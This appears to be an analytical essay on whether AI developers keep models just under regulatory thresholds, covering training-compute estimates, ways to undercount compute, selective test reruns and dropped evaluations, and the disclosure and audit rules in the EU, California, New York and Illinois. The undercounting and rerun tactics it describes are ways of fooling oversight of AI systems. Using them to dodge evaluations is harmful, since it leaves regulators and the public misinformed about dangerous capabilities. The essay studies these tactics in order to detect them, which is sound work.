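Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The list stops in mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how fast the total will grow.

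| Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (estimate) | about 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 (Epoch AI forecast) | not given | about 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (Kumar and Manning forecast) | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (range 45 to 148) |
| 2030 (Epoch AI forecast) | not given | 235 (range 61 to 528) |

These numbers are much larger than the 16 capability scores, but only models near the line would count. On Epoch AI's list, nine of the 33 models have estimates between 10²⁵ and twice that. If that share stayed the same, the median forecast would put about 45 models in that band by the end of 2028. With a similar number just below the line, an analyst could detect a two-to-one excess. The share will probably fall as the largest models move further above the line, and a band that wide would also include many models that no developer had trimmed.

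A compute threshold also can't saturate. Developers drop a capability test once models outgrow it, but they keep releasing small and medium-sized models whose training compute could fall near 10²⁵ FLOP.

Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to models from 2017 to 2023, before the EU's duties applied, so it estimates roughly how many models would pass each line if developers ignored the line. They recognise that regulation could make developers less willing to release models above a line, which would make the forecast too high, but they did not test for this. Comparing the forecast with the eventual count would be a crude test, because the forecast's range is 103 to 306 and dozens of models could be missing without anyone being able to tell.

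### Why the compute figures are too blurred

Most of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI took only one, for the model Inflection-2, from the developer's announcement. When it has no better information, it estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. It checked this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is well above it.

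Errors this large would hide a cluster. Suppose 40 models actually lie within 10% of the line, 30 below it and 10 above. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimates would put about 20 models on each side of the line, and more than nine in ten would fall outside the 10% window. With loan covenants, bunching likewise showed up in companies' true figures but not in the estimates from databases.

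An estimator's assumption can also decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, just under the threshold. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵, exactly on the threshold. It made the sensible guess that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 did better on benchmarks.

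Better disclosure would solve only part of the problem, because developers and regulators don't agree on what to count. A developer can get under the threshold by training a smaller model or by counting fewer of its operations, much as a company can reach a profit by postponing maintenance or by changing an accounting estimate. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe several ways to undercount. A developer could leave out abandoned training runs. It could leave out a larger "teacher" model whose outputs it used to train the final one, as they say the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it reported direct costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. It could also publish a half-trained model, then treat it as a free public resource and count only the work done afterwards. They recommend itemised reports that an auditor could check.

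Heim and Koessler are less worried. They argue that cutting compute generally makes a model less capable, so a developer that cuts compute to stay under the line also reduces the risk. They consider the exact counting method unimportant because compute grows about fourfold a year. That may be right for a regulator who only wants to catch the largest models, but small differences matter a lot in a bunching test. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They report that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and about 14% in one of the largest cases they knew of. An extra 14% would take a model from 9 × 10²⁴ to just over the line, and the AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning in the count.

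Rapid growth also means that few large models land near the line. If a developer releases one flagship model a year and each uses 4.5 times as much compute as the last, the chance that any of them falls within 10% of a fixed line is about 13%. Most models near 10²⁵ will therefore be smaller ones. A developer that already has a bigger model above the line has less to gain from keeping a small one below it, since it needs a safety framework anyway. A company with no model above the line yet probably has the strongest incentive to stay below it.

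The official record may not help much either. Article 52 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A bunching test needs data on models on both sides of the threshold, and such a list would leave out most of those just below it.

Changing the Commission's threshold would provide a useful experiment. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models expected to pass 10²⁵ within months, but that the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold moved to 10²⁶ and the bunching moved with it, innocent explanations such as a common size of computer cluster would no longer work. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, which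 would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. Developers would find it harder to stop just short of such a threshold, because a rival's next model could shift it.

Even a clear cluster under 10²⁵ would not show whether capability scores are honest. It would show that some developers deliberately avoid regulation, which is legal and, if they really train smaller models, close to what the law intended. Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now get much of their improvement from letting models reason longer when answering questions, which the training total doesn't measure.

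### What developers would have to publish

A test of capability scores needs thresholds that developers fix and date before they run any evaluations. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers studying how much a model helps people do harm preregister their studies by filing a plan before collecting data. They suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register, where independent reviewers could see the plan without a sensitive protocol becoming public. This would address developers' reasonable objection that details of a bioweapons test could help an attacker. Testers find flaws in new tests, so the register would have to allow changes. If developers dated each change and reported the result against both the old and new thresholds, an analyst could see cases like Anthropic's protocol trial.

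Developers would also need to report every run and every attempt. Suppose a model is equally likely to score above or below its threshold on any given run. If the team reruns the test once whenever the score is above, and publishes the second result, three-quarters of the published scores will be below. With up to three reruns, 94% will be. An analyst who can see all the runs can use the first one from each test, which restores the even split. Full records would also show whether a published score was the best attempt or the average.

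Developers should report standard errors with their scores so that analysts can pool results from different tests, as researchers on publication bias pool *z* statistics. They should also say which sources of error are included. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to plan sample sizes that give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They found that studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods.

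A capability test that every developer ran in the same way would help most. Vaccaro and colleagues write that companies now measure similar risks with incompatible tasks and scoring rules. A shared test would put many models on one scale with one threshold, and scores from different companies are less dependent on one another than five scores from one model. Outsiders could also run the test if they had enough access.

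Shared data would also allow a check that doesn't depend on a histogram. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a new model's scores on public benchmarks to predict how much it will help people cause harm, with a formula fitted to earlier models. They want to save money on human trials, but an analyst could also use the prediction in place of an outside retest, to see whether reported results fall furthest below it when they are just under a threshold. There are still too few human trials to fit such a formula well.

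Finally, developers would have to disclose which tests they dropped and the last score on each. Suppose 100 honest scores split evenly around their thresholds, and developers stop reporting 20 of the 50 tests whose thresholds their models have just crossed. That would leave 50 published scores below the thresholds and 30 above. A one-sided binomial test gives that split a *p*-value of about 0.02, although every published score is accurate.

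### What the rules already require

The EU comes closest to collecting this information, but developers send it to a regulator. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission says most relevant developers have signed it. Its safety chapter commits each signatory to define its own "systemic risk tiers", the levels of risk at which it must add safeguards, and to describe and justify them in a framework. Any update to the framework must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The developer must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

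A dated changelog is nearly what a bunching test needs, but the developer only has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. By then it may already have seen most of its test results, so an analyst would want the framework confirmed before the first test run.

Two other commitments in the Code could also help, though its drafters may not have intended them for this purpose. Developers agree to run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at set points throughout a model's development, and the results would help distinguish release timing from shading. Developers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. If models kept arriving later than forecast and just below the next tier, the AI Office would have a reason to look more closely.

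The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also request access to a model to test it. No outsider could assemble a comparable set of results from several companies, so a bunching test is more practical for the AI Office than for an academic. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means.

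The US state laws put more emphasis on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The summary need not include every run, or any score. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Both laws let developers write their own frameworks, so they will not by themselves produce common tests or thresholds.

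An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can see a company's test logs can look for selective reruns without a histogram, by checking whether teams repeated tests more often when the score was above the threshold than when it was below. One company's logs might hold enough runs to tell. In accounting, the gap at zero faded more in audited annual figures than in unaudited quarterly ones, though auditors were probably only part of the reason. For the Illinois audits to have a similar effect, auditors will have to look at how developers ran their tests, not only at whether they followed their own frameworks.

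### How long the wait would be

Suppose five independent scores near a threshold appear each year, all on tests where crossing has consequences. That is probably generous, since Anthropic's 2025 cards contained only about five, mostly for thresholds where crossing no longer had consequences.

The table shows how long an analyst would have to wait to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of scores below the line, using the simple one-sided count. The last column assumes 20 scores a year, which might be possible if four developers each supplied five scores on a common test.

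| True excess below the threshold | Wait at 5 scores a year | Wait at 20 scores a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | about 2 years | under 6 months |
| 3 to 1 | about 5 years | just over 1 year |
| 2 to 1 | about 11 years | about 3 years |
| 1.5 to 1 | about 31 years | about 8 years |

A nine-to-one excess would mean that nearly every developer with a score just over the line had found a way under it. To produce that excess in the rerun example, each team would have to allow itself two or three extra tries. Milder shading is more plausible and would take much longer to detect. Clearing developers would take longer still. If there were no shading, an analyst with five scores a year would need about 14 years to show that the excess was smaller than two to one.

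These figures also assume that developers behave the same way for all eleven years, which is hard to believe when Anthropic replaced its numerical thresholds within a year. A two-to-one excess that lasted only three years would typically leave 10 scores below the line and 5 above, giving a *p*-value of 0.15.

Regulators could speed this up by setting several thresholds on each test, so that most new models would score near one of them. Bank lenders similarly set covenants close to a company's current figures. But each threshold would have to carry a real duty, or developers would have no reason to nudge scores below it. Splitting one large duty into many small ones would also weaken the incentive at each threshold, so although more scores would fall near a threshold, they would probably show less bunching.
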